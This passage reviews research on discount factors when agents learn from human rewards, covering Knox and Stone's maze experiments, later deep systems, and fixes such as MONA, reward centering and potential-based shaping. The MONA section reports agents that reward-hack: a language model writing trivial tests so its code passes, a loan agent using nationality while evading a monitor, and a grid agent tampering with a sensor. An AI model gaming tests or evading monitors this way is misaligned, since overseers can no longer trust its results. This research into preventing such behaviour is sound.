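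To find out how local bias affects learning from people, Knox and Stone wrote a second program, aVI-TAMER (the "a" stands for asynchronous). It learns the same reward model as VI-TAMER and also makes the move with the highest estimated return. It simulates paths of 40 moves from the robot's current cell and updates the estimates along each path, instead of sweeping the maze. A search rule called UCT (Upper Confidence Trees) chooses the paths. It tries every move from a cell once, then favors moves that have a high estimate or that it has rarely tried.

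In the continuing maze, this program made a median of 589 updates per move, or about 15 simulated paths. That is nearly enough to try all 16 combinations of the next two moves. After those two moves, each path follows the highest stored estimates, so it tends to turn back toward familiar cells.

### Why familiar cells look better

Suppose the reward model predicts +0.3 for every move in the maze, roughly what Sophie's trainers gave per action. This model contains no information about where the water is, and at γ = 0.99 every cell is worth 30. VI-TAMER's estimates all start at zero, and after 40 full sweeps every one has risen to 9.9, so the constant reward gives the robot no reason to prefer one direction.

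Under local planning, the estimates differ depending on how often the program has updated each cell. A cell updated 40 times is at about 9.9, one updated ten times is at 2.9, and one never updated is still at zero. To get the robot to step into the cell that was never updated instead of the one updated 40 times, the trainer would have to make up a difference of nearly 10 with rewards for a single move.

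So the robot returns to familiar cells, and the program updates them again, which raises their estimates further. The trainer can only react to moves the robot makes, and the robot makes none near the water. Knox and Stone point out that the robot would have to reach the water to learn the rewards that could lead it there.

In the episodic maze, a circling robot could be maximizing its return correctly. Here the route to the water may well have the highest return, but the robot misses it because its estimates for distant cells are wrong.

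Knox and Stone illustrated this by replaying four recorded training sessions to both programs, so both had the same experience and rewards. They stopped each replay as soon as the learned rewards made the shortest route to the water the best policy. At that point, the local planner's estimates for many cells far from the robot's track were still zero. The planner had simulated 1,000 paths per move for this test, or up to 40,000 updates, about eight times as many as VI-TAMER makes in live training, so a simple shortage of updates can't explain the zeros.

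### Local planning with live trainers

Knox and Stone then compared the programs with people, using γ = 0.99 throughout. After filtering, 22 trainers taught the full planner in the continuing maze, 19 taught the local planner in the same maze, and 18 taught the local planner in the episodic maze. The limit was again ten trips to the water or 450 moves.

In the continuing maze, full planning worked better than local planning. More robots with full planning completed all ten trips (p = 0.0001), and they first reached the water after an average of 93 moves (median 70), compared with 272 (median 250) for robots with local planning. A typical trainer of a local planner watched the robot wander for more than three minutes before it first reached the water.

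The local planner also made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much. Each additional level of search multiplies the number of paths by four, so even 16 times as many updates would let the program search less than two moves further ahead.

Their explanation also partly blames positive reward for the failure, but the evidence for that is weaker. If praise keeps the robot near familiar cells, the more generous trainers should have done worse. Among the 19 trainers of the local planner in the continuing maze, the correlation between reward positivity and success was slightly positive and not significant (0.19, p = 0.45). A group this small could easily hide a moderate effect, and because a robot that succeeds also earns more praise, any harm from praise would be harder to detect. The experiment shows that local planning hurt, but the role of praise remains a plausible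 hypothesis.

Making the task continuing did not clearly help the local planner. None of the three tests comparing its continuing and episodic versions came near significance (all p > 0.49). The episodic version still showed two signs of the positive-circuit problem. Trainers whose feedback was more positive had less success (a correlation of −0.50, p = 0.035). Also, seven of the nine episodic robots that made a perfect trip within their first five trips later fell back to a longer route, compared with four of 11 in the continuing version (p = 0.09).

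Knox and Stone suspect that trainers reward more generously once the robot has done the task perfectly, which makes delay more attractive in an episodic task. They also suggest that the episodic version did no worse overall because only in that version can a trainer succeed by punishing everything.

### The mountain car without an ending

Knox and Stone also reran the mountain car task with the 19 frozen reward models, this time sending the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. The learning algorithm, the extended Sarsa(λ), is also locally biased.

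The car did better in the continuing version at every γ of 0.3 and above, by a statistically significant margin that was 4.7 steps per trip at γ = 0.3 and 153 at γ = 0.99. The best average score in either version came in the continuing task at γ = 0.7. It was 8.4 steps better than the score at γ = 0, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.25). Scores worsened steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and were poor above 0.9.

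This result complicates the explanation from the maze. The people who produced these reward models had watched complete trips up the hill, so the models contained rewards for the states near the top, and missing feedback near the goal can't be what held the car back at high γ. The agent's value estimates may have grown fastest in the valley, where it spent most of its time. Or the praise may have been uneven enough that rocking in the valley earned more reward per step than driving out, in which case better planning would not have helped. Telling these explanations apart would require computing the best possible policy for each reward model, which the experiment did not do.

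### A pit closer than the water

In their last study, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. Punishing everything no longer works, because it sends the robot into the pit in the episodic version and gives the robot no direction in the continuing version.

This experiment also used γ = 0.99, and each group started with 20 trainers. After filtering, 15 trainers remained for the full planner in the continuing version and 16 in the episodic version, while 14 remained for the local planner in each version. The table gives the p-values for the comparisons Knox and Stone published.

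| Comparison | Which did better | Ten trips to the water | Number of trips | Moves before first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner: continuing or episodic | continuing | < 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Continuing task: full or local planner | full | 0.26 | 0.057 | 0.026 |
| Episodic task: full or local planner | local | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.52 |
| Local planner: continuing or episodic | no clear difference | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

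The full planner clearly does better with the continuing task. Knox and Stone had also predicted that the pit would give the continuing version a larger lead among local planners, but it did not.

Surprisingly, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one in the episodic task. A program that searches the whole maze reliably finds any loop worth more than the water, while one that looks only a few moves ahead can overlook the loop and may reach the water instead. Knox and Stone write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it." A designer who relied on this would see the robot get worse on a faster computer, because it could plan further ahead.

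The table has twelve tests, so a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence by itself. But the result fits the pattern among Ho and colleagues' dogs, where the ones that planned got home less often than the ones that learned by trial and error.

Local planners also seemed to do better with the pit than without it. Knox and Stone suggest that the pit may have helped because a robot that goes there collects experience and reward in new cells, some of which help it find the water. They are reluctant to conclude much from the comparison because the two studies used different trainers at different times.

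### Optimistic starting values

If unvisited states look bad because their estimates start at zero, one remedy is to start the estimates high. Untried states then look promising, and the agent explores them until experience lowers their estimates. Programmers often use this method when a written rule supplies the reward.

Optimism is a much bigger problem when a person is watching. An optimistic robot has to try moves that the trainer has already discouraged in similar places, so it will seem to ignore the feedback. Trying each of the 120 combinations of cell and move once would take at least 96 seconds, over a quarter of the longest training session. In a larger task, the trainer would lose patience long before the robot had tried everything. The extra exploration also slows learning, and fast learning is one of the main reasons to train an agent this way.

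Knox and Stone explained in 2013 that the changing reward model adds another difficulty. If the program resets its estimates to a high value after every move, it loses what it has calculated so far. If it sets them high only once, they are no longer optimistic by the time the trainer's later rewards change the model. They concluded at the time that optimistic estimates were "not an option in complex domains". Making the reward model optimistic instead would also lead to exhaustive exploration.

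By 2014, Knox and Stone thought that mild optimism might work, with the reward model starting at a guess of the trainer's average reward. In a continuing task, starting every return estimate at c/(1 − γ) is exactly equivalent to starting at zero and subtracting c from every reward. For c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the starting value would be 30, and the untouched cells in the earlier example would no longer look worse than the familiar ones. Wan and colleagues apply the same principle when they subtract a running average reward. A guess that is too low would leave some of the bias in place, and one that is too high would bring back the exhaustive exploration. Knox and Stone left testing with live trainers to future work.

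### Deep networks trained by live feedback

Deep neural networks made it possible to train agents that take images as input instead of a cell number, and such agents can't sweep through all their states. Knox and Stone had recommended a short horizon for practical applications of this kind. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), the best-known successor to TAMER, kept γ at 0 and replaced the simple reward model with a deep network. After 15 minutes of live feedback, and with no task reward, its agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people do.

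At γ = 0, an agent can't gain by looping, but it can still get stuck in a loop for another reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues built their own version of Deep TAMER as a comparison and trained it to walk around the edge of a room in Minecraft. It got stuck turning one way and then the other. They attribute this to credit assignment, because the program spread each key press over the moves of the previous two seconds, so feedback meant for a turn in one direction also counted toward the opposite turn.

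Arumugam and colleagues' main system, Deep COACH, treats each human reward as a judgment of the action relative to the agent's usual behavior, so it does not add up rewards over the future. It learned to walk the perimeter and to find a gold block from fewer than 100 signals, without a task reward. The researchers note that a conventional agent given positive rewards at the corners would learn only to stay at one corner and keep collecting reward there. They did not test this. Two of them did all the training, so the feedback may differ from that of untrained people.

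*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) combines the two horizons. One network learns the long-run return from a task reward of −0.01 per step and +1 at the goal, and another predicts the immediate human reward, as at γ = 0. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the weight on human reward shrinks toward zero during training. Praise can therefore influence the agent's choices early in training, but it is never added up over future steps into a return.

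This design outperformed one that added the feedback to the task reward, the arrangement in which loops could arise. But the comparison used simulated trainers that gave +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the goal and −1 for any other. In the maze, such rewards can't add up to a gain on any loop, because each step closer to the goal must be canceled by a step away. People rarely reward so evenly, and the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) similarly objects that feedback computed from distance may not represent people, who tend toward positive reward.

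*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest later case of a long horizon. Fifty people with no experience of the algorithm each trained agents for ten minutes per task by moving a mouse over a scale from bad to good. The program converted the mouse's position into a reward at every step, added it to the task reward and maximized the return at γ = 0.99. In two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching an opponent, success rates were up to 30% higher than for the same algorithm without human reward. Zhang and colleagues report no loops.

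The task reward in these experiments explains why no loops should be expected. In both mazes it was −1 for each step and +10 at the goal, while the human reward ranged from −1 to 1. Even with the maximum human reward, a step before the goal totaled zero, so no loop could produce a net gain. Episodes also ended after 15 seconds at most. The third task, a version of Bowling, always lasts ten rolls, so the agent can't prolong it.

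The step penalty also reverses the effect of starting at zero. If rewards are negative, the estimates for visited states fall, so unvisited states look better. GUIDE's agents explored the treasure maze faster than agents without a trainer, but both had the same penalty, so the advantage must have come from the feedback.

| System | γ applied to human reward | Task reward | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
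| Deep TAMER | 0 | none | a later reimplementation alternated between two turns |
| DQN-TAMER | 0 | yes, with a long horizon | simulated rewards cannot pay for one |
| Deep COACH | none, no summing | none | none described |
| GUIDE | 0.99 | yes | none reported, and the step penalty rules out a net gain |

Only GUIDE sums human reward over a long horizon, and its step penalty removes the gain an agent would get from looping. Its success is therefore weak evidence about an agent that learns only from a person's rewards in a large task, the case that worried Knox and Stone.

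*Pref-GUIDE*, which continues training GUIDE's agents after the person leaves, plots the 50 trainers' feedback and shows that people often rated nearly identical behavior very differently at different times. The paper suggests that trainers praise an agent for trying at first and expect results later. A reward model fitted to the whole session mixes the two standards, so an agent with a long horizon could keep collecting praise that its trainer would no longer give.

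*Pref-GUIDE* avoids this by comparing only clips from the same five seconds and training the model to predict which of two clips the person rated higher. Adding a constant to every predicted reward changes none of these comparisons, so they don't determine the overall level of reward. GUIDE's guarantee that a step before the goal never earns a positive total therefore no longer holds automatically. Still, when the models of all 50 trainers voted on each comparison, the resulting agents outperformed ones trained on expert-written rewards in both mazes.

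## Whether a short horizon is a fix or a workaround

Deep TAMER could train a deep network on key presses without any planning because its γ was 0. The return from an action is then only the reward for that action, so the reward model already gives the value of every action in every state, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. This makes learning supervised, meaning that the program fits a function to labeled examples, which here are moves labeled with the trainer's rewards. Knox and Stone count this as a practical advantage because supervised learning has been studied more and has better tools for choosing features and models. An agent that estimates long-run returns has a harder job because its labels depend on its own estimates for later states, which change whenever the reward model changes.

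At γ = 0, rewards can't add up around a loop, because the agent gives no weight to the reward it could earn again after stepping back. A trainer who gives generous rewards does no harm either.

An agent with γ = 0 still needs the trainer to rate the right move highest in each place. Many of the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' study rewarded any step along the path, even one away from the house. If such a trainer praises both directions equally, the agent has no reason to prefer either, so it may also pace back and forth, although it gains nothing by pacing.

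### Steps and seconds

Most agents that learned from people before 2012 had fairly short horizons, though few used a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors, some by writing to the researchers. In episodic tasks, the baking robot Sophie used 0.75 and another project used 0.9. In continuing tasks, an agent in a text-based online community used 0.7, and two robot projects used 0.75 and 0.9. The prosthesis controller used 0.99 and looks like the exception.

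But the controller's steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away is multiplied by γ 200 times. The table compares the controller with two agents whose step lengths are also known.

| Agent | Step length | γ | Horizon | Weight of a reward one second later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthesis controller | 5 ms | 0.99 | 0.5 s | 0.13 |
| Simulated car | 150 ms | 0.7 | 0.5 s | 0.09 |
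| Simulated car | 150 ms | 0.99 | 15 s | 0.94 |
| Kermitbot | 800 ms | 0.7 | 2.7 s | 0.64 |
| Kermitbot | 800 ms | 0.99 | 80 s | 0.99 |

The controller at γ = 0.99 and the car at γ = 0.7 discount future reward at about the same rate per second. Kermitbot would need a γ of about 0.2 to match the controller's rate.

Trainers give rewards in real time, so the value of a loop depends on the horizon in seconds. If circling earns a net reward of one key press per second, it is worth about half a press to the prosthesis controller and about 80 presses to Kermitbot at γ = 0.99. γ is therefore a poor guide to the risk of looping unless the step length is also known. Knox and Stone's list gives a step length only for the prosthesis controller, so we can't tell from it how many seconds ahead the other agents looked.

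The controller's half-second horizon may have mainly served to cover the trainer's reaction time. A key press made 0.3 seconds after the movement it refers to arrives 60 steps late. If the program credits the press to the step on which it arrives, the movement still gets 55% of the credit at γ = 0.99 but almost none at γ = 0.7.

### Foresight in the feedback

The case for calling a short horizon a fix is that a trainer's praise already reflects a judgment about the agent's later moves. When Kermitbot turns into the right corridor, the trainer approves because the corridor leads to the water. An agent that adds the predicted rewards for later moves to that approval counts those moves twice.

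The double counting is easy to see with an idealized trainer who rates each move in the corridor by how near it leaves the agent to the goal. Entering the goal rates 1, and each move still needed multiplies the rating by 0.9. In the last cell, stepping forward rates 1 and stepping back rates 0.81, because the agent then needs two more moves. Stepping forward again, back into the last cell, rates 0.9. Each rating equals the return from making that move and then following the best policy, in a task that gives a reward of 1 on arrival with γ = 0.9, so the trainer has made no mistake.

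An agent with γ = 0 takes the highest-rated move everywhere and walks straight to the goal. An agent that treats the ratings as rewards and sums them at γ = 0.9 gets 8.5 from pacing between the last two cells forever and 1 from finishing. Every move's rating includes credit for reaching the goal, so pacing collects that credit repeatedly for an arrival that can happen only once. With these ratings, pacing becomes worth more than finishing once γ reaches 0.18.

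Making the task continuing doesn't help here. With γ near 1, the optimal policy is the one with the highest average reward per move. Pacing averages 0.86, while walking a corridor of 19 moves from start to goal averages 0.46.

The same trainer could instead subtract the best available rating in each place, so that right moves score 0 and all others score below 0. Then no loop has a positive total, so an agent can safely sum the scores. A designer usually doesn't know which scale a trainer is using, but at γ = 0 it doesn't matter, because both scales rank the moves in each place the same way.

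Real feedback seems to contain foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that often found it, and the dog experiments suggest that people use rewards to tell a learner what to do. But a trainer who praises a beginner for trying, or rewards an empty bowl as a hint to pick it up, isn't rating the long-run value of the last move. A fix that relies on the trainer's foresight is also limited by how well the trainer can foresee results.

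### Loops that stay in the reward model

Setting γ = 0, however, changes only how the agent uses the reward model. All ten reward models from Kermitbot's γ = 0 group contained a positive circuit, even though all ten robots learned the task. If someone later raises γ, perhaps so the agent will plan, it can start looping through a circuit instead of finishing the task, as happened when Knox and Stone replayed the mountain-car trainers' rewards.

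No value of γ above 0 prevents looping with every trainer. The corridor agent starts looping at γ = 0.82 with the original rewards, at 0.62 if the trainer never punishes, and at 0.18 with the idealized trainer's ratings. The designer has to choose γ before the trainer has given any rewards, and so can't know the threshold in advance.

Replacing the discount with a hard cutoff doesn't solve the looping problem. Suppose the corridor agent counts its next three moves in full and ignores everything after them. In the last cell, it gets 1 for finishing at once and 1.5 for stepping back, stepping forward and then finishing. So it steps back, returns, and faces the same choice with three new moves to count, which means it never finishes even though it always plans to. With the original rewards, only a cutoff of one or two moves avoids this loop.

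The other complaint is that at γ = 0 the trainer has to teach the agent the right move in each place, which Knox and Stone describe as being forced to "micromanage" it. At γ near 1, a programmer can define the whole maze task with one rule that gives 0 for the move that reaches the water and −1 for every other move. The agent can then work out the route by planning. At γ = 0, the same rule helps only in the cell next to the water, because everywhere else all four moves get −1.

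An agent that has learned only a list of approved moves can't find a better route than the one its trainer knows, and it can't adapt when that route changes. An agent with a reward function that describes the goal could in principle do both. Knox and Stone tested whether their trainers' rewards made this possible.

### What the trained robots had learned

They took the continuing-maze robots that had reached the water five times within 300 moves. These robots had all learned a good route, so any further differences would show what else they had learned.

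In the first test, each robot started from each of ten cells off the shortest route and had 100 moves to reach the water. Robots trained with a higher γ reached it more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached the water from all ten cells.

For the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route with an obstacle two cells below the water. They gave zero reward to the two moves that used to lead into the blocked cell, since nobody had told the robot how the trainer would react to them. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots still reached the water within 100 moves. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none below 0.9. Fisher's exact test comparing γ = 0.99 with γ = 0.9 gives p = 0.02.

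At γ = 0, the robot is almost certain to get stuck at the obstacle, because a trainer who teaches the shortest route tends to punish the moves that a detour requires. Pushing against the obstacle scores 0 and turning back scores less than 0, so the robot keeps pushing. At γ = 0.99, the value of reaching the water can outweigh a few punished moves on the way.

Ten of the 19 robots at γ = 0.99 failed too, so their trainers' rewards may have conveyed more about the route than the goal. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer who gives +1 for every move on the intended path and −1 for every other move conveys nothing about the goal, and their trainers described strategies like this. A long horizon lets an agent use information about the goal only if the trainer's rewards contain it.

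The robots' training may also explain part of the difference. Knox and Stone note that robots with different values of γ may have spent different amounts of time in the tested cells. A robot that had wandered through a side passage would have received feedback there, and could find its way later because of that feedback, whatever its horizon. Replaying the same training session to agents with different values of γ would separate the two explanations. Knox and Stone used such replays to compare planners, but not for these tests.

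The results also come from favorable conditions, with a tiny continuing maze and a full planner. The local planner, which is closer to what a larger task would require, often failed to reach the water even on the normal route.

Knox and Stone recommend a short horizon for current applications, because large tasks make local planning hard to avoid. For research, they recommend a long horizon, which they expect to bring the greatest future gains, probably in continuing tasks. In both cases, they want designers to choose a γ that suits the rewards people give, rather than rely on trainers to adapt to it.

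### Short horizons and inaccurate models

A short horizon can also help for a reason unrelated to loops. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between the γ used to evaluate a policy and the γ used to find one. The two should be equal if the planner has an exact model of the environment. But if the planner has estimated the model from limited data, planning with a lower γ can produce a better policy, even when that policy is evaluated at the higher γ.

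They explain this as overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data. For a fixed set of states, actions and rewards, they count the policies that could be the best one in some possible environment, where the environment determines which state follows each action. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is just one such policy, as long as no two actions tie for the highest reward. The number never falls as γ rises. For γ close to 1, it is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided the best available reward isn't the same in every state. For a task with Kermitbot's 30 cells and four moves, this lower bound is 4²⁸, or about 72 quadrillion policies. With so many candidates and little data, a planner can easily choose a policy that looks good only because of accidents in the data.

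Their bound on the loss from planning with an estimated environment has one term for each side of the trade-off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γₑ − γ)Rₘ / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + 2Rₘ/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2|S||A|N/δ) / (2n)].

Here γₑ is the discount factor that defines success, γ is the one the planner uses, Rₘ is the largest possible reward, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term accounts for the loss from looking less far ahead than the task requires, and it is zero when γ = γₑ. The second accounts for the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

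Simulations showed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random tasks, sampled every action in every state 2, 5, 10 or 20 times, and scored the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. The loss was U-shaped in the planning γ. The best planning γ was below 0.99 and rose with the number of samples.

Human feedback is scarce. A Kermitbot session of 300 moves gives an average of 2.5 visits to each of the 120 combinations of cell and move, and the robot visits many of them far less often. However, the bound above assumes exact rewards and an estimated map, while Kermitbot has an exact map and estimates the rewards. Jiang and colleagues prove a second bound that allows errors in both the rewards and the map.

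More data would also cure overfitting, but it wouldn't remove a positive circuit, because the loop is in the trainer's rewards. Even a reward model that predicted every key press perfectly would contain it. Farquhar and colleagues draw the same distinction between overfitting and reward hacking, where an agent scores well by doing something its designer doesn't want. Lowering γ can help with both problems, so if an agent improves afterward, we can't tell from that which one it had.

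*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) develops bounds that also depend on how much an agent's actions can change the next state. If they can't change it at all, using γ = 0 doesn't hurt performance. The paper's example is a recommendation system whose current suggestions don't affect the outcome of later ones. The paper also finds support for short horizons when the agent observes only part of the state. In a maze, every move decides where the robot will be next, so by the paper's measure Kermitbot's task is as far as possible from the case where γ = 0 is safe. A robot with γ = 0 can succeed there only because the trainer's rewards already account for the later effects of each move.

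### Approval in place of a long horizon

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately build in this reliance on foresight. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), trains an agent at γ = 0 on the sum of the environment's immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer, which can be a person or a model, has to judge the step without seeing what it led to.

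MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an unwanted strategy whose steps are worth taking only in combination. Pacing in the corridor fits this description, since the step back loses 0.5 unless a step forward follows. Penalizing such strategies works only if the overseer recognizes them. MONA instead removes the agent's incentive to set them up, because later rewards don't affect the current step.

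In theory, MONA can do as well as long-horizon training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected return of the best policy from the next state, the agent follows a policy that is optimal for the original task. If the approval instead equals an expert's expected return, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can therefore do better than a copy of the expert, which partly answers the complaint about micromanaging.

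They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, each with a loophole that an agent could exploit over several steps.

- In the programming task, a language model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it came to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but clearly better on separate, reliable ones.
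- In a simulated loan task, a monitor was supposed to keep the applicant's nationality out of the decision. The ordinary agent used nationality anyway without triggering the monitor. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without it, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.
- In a small grid world, an agent could earn extra reward by interfering with a sensor. The longer its horizon, the more often it did so, while the agent trained with MONA did the task as intended.

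In the first two settings, both kinds of training used exactly the same rewards for each step, so the difference came from the horizon.

In the grid world, an agent without any approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. With noisy approval, a somewhat longer horizon made up for the noise, and some horizons still gave good performance without interference. The right horizon therefore depended on how good the overseer's foresight was, much as the safe γ in the corridor depends on the trainer.

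Reward hacking returned, even with γ still at 0, when Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of a model complete the decision after each step and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the copy's decision. A trainer at a keyboard mostly avoids this problem, since a press usually refers to something that happened a fraction of a second earlier. But if the trainer waits to see how an attempt ends before praising its steps, the approval depends on outcomes again.

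Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA won't learn strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance, including very good ones. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent undesired actions that are rewarded within a single step, so the designer has to make the steps small enough to judge. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. They present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

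They also show that a shorter horizon doesn't guarantee safer or weaker behavior. An agent can take the first step of an unwanted strategy because that step happens to give a high reward, and then exploit the strategy. In one of their small examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible return, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

The overseer's estimates in the grid world came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which no one would have in a real application. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, therefore replaced them with learned estimates. Heath first checked Google DeepMind's released results for the grid world, where ordinary training ended in reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. The new overseer used one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict reward hacking, and approved a step according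 to the difference between their predictions.

With the best of these overseers, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely does the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of reward hacking may reflect poor learning more than good oversight. Heath expects that longer training could bring back either competence or reward hacking, and the pilot runs don't show which.

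## Changing the reward instead of the horizon

A designer who wants the agent to plan ahead can keep γ near 1 and change the rewards instead. The corridor is a convenient test for such changes. With +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, an agent at γ = 0.99 gets 24.6 by pacing in front of the goal forever and 1 by entering it. A repair has to make entering the goal worth more than pacing, ideally without requiring the designer to know in advance where the goal is or whether ending the episode is good.

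### Subtracting a constant

The pacing agent earns an average of 0.25 per move, so the simplest fix is to subtract a constant c from every reward until the average for pacing is no longer positive. The table shows the returns at γ = 0.99 in the episodic corridor. The last two columns are for an agent at the start, 19 moves from the goal and one move from a pit, whose trainer gives −0.5 for entering the pit.

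| c | Last cell: finishing | Last cell: pacing forever | Start: walking to the goal | Start: entering the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24.6 | 17.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.4 | 13.0 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −75.4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −95.4 | −3.5 | −1.7 |

Subtracting 0.25 is enough to make the agent finish. In general, no circuit has a positive total once c is at least the highest average reward per move of any circuit. For a dog trainer who gives +0.5 for every step along the path and +1 for entering the house, c has to be at least 0.5. At 0.5, walking on the path earns nothing, entering the house still earns 0.5, and the dog's best plan is to go straight home.

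If c is too large, every move gives a negative reward and the agent heads for the nearest ending, which at c = 1.2 is the pit. This agent behaves well for c between about 0.24 and 1.09, but that range depends on the trainer's habits and the length of the corridor, neither of which the designer knows beforehand.

In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) have the agent find the constant itself by keeping a running estimate of its average reward, which it subtracts from each reward. They designed the method for continuing tasks, and Wan and colleagues used a version of it to undo the harm from adding 100 to every reward. Naik and colleagues illustrate its effect with a loop of three states in which one move earns 3 and the other two earn nothing. At γ = 0.99, centering changes the states' values from 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

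Naik and colleagues tested reward centering on a task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. Ordinary Q-learning got worse as γ approached 1, but the centered version did not. At γ = 0.999, the ordinary learner's estimates were about 1,434, compared with 0.5 for the centered one. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward substantially changed the ordinary learner's progress but hardly affected the centered learner's. Wan and colleagues found that centering raised the reward per step on simulated robots by an average of 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

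Naik and colleagues warn against centering rewards in episodic tasks. If a programmer gives −1 per step to make the agent hurry to a goal, the average reward is −1, so every centered reward is zero and all policies are equally good.

Live trainers add another problem because their rewards drift. In the longest dog experiment by Ho and colleagues, the reward for a correct step fell from about 0.9 to 0.43 as the dog improved. Suppose an agent's running average is still 0.65 when its trainer's reward has fallen to 0.43. Each correct step then counts as −0.22. The 19 steps to the goal add up to −3.8, while entering the pit gives only −1.15, so the agent jumps into the pit.

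A lagging average doesn't cause this problem in a continuing task, but centering can't remove a loop that gives more reward per move than the route to the goal. If a trainer praises only the last few moves and ignores steps back, subtracting the same number from every reward still leaves pacing back and forth with more reward per move than the route.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Potential-based shaping, the rule that Ng and colleagues proposed after the bicycle and soccer robot failures, doesn't depend on choosing the right constant. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the programmer adds

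F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a move from s to s′. At γ = 1, a step from one cell to the next and back earns Φ(b) − Φ(a) + Φ(a) − Φ(b) = 0, and the potentials cancel in the same way around any longer loop. Below γ = 1 the cancellation takes place in the discounted sum. Each move adds γΦ(s′), and the next move subtracts the same amount, because the agent discounts it by one more factor of γ. Along an endless path only −Φ(s₀), the potential of the first state, remains. The same holds for a path that ends, provided the absorbing state has a potential of zero.

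The extra reward therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward of another form may make a worse policy look best.

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the number of moves left to the goal. At γ = 0.99, entering the goal from the last cell earns 1. Stepping back from that cell earns −0.98 and stepping forward again earns 1.01, so each lap totals 0.03. After discounting, though, pacing back and forth forever is worth exactly 1, the same as finishing.

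Because of this tie, potential-based shaping alone can't convey what the trainer wants. When a programmer adds F to a task reward, such as −1 per move, the task reward determines whether finishing or pacing is better. In interactive shaping, the key presses are the only reward, so if a designer turned all of them into differences of potential, every policy would be equally good at any γ below 1. The designer could break the tie by giving the goal a nonzero potential, but this amounts to a bonus for reaching a particular ending, and the designer would have to know that the ending is good.

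People also don't naturally express advice as potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state, so they give that action a potential of 1 and everything else 0. At γ = 1, the agent gets a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the action, so the advice discourages it.

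Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any advice into potentials automatically. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function Φ, for the expert's advice R with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R(s, a). The left side has the form of F and the right side is the advice. The agent seemed to get both the expert's advice and the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

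They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice gave +1 for every move right or down. When they added it directly to the task reward, the agent got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a positive circuit. With the converted advice, the agent learned faster than one without any advice. In a pole-balancing task, agents with converted advice ended up balancing the pole for an average of 9,982 of 10,000 steps, compared with 9,511 for direct advice and 5,115 for no advice, using the best γ for each. Direct advice did well there because a loop keeps the episode going, which is the aim of the task.

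But the rearranged equation gives a reason for doubt, because if the converted reward equals the advice, an agent that maximizes it is maximizing the advice and can still loop. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The conversion lowers the value of each action by the current Φ, which differs between actions and keeps changing. The 2015 proof allowed only for the initial Φ, which is zero. To recover the best policy for the task, the agent has to add the current Φ back before it chooses an action.

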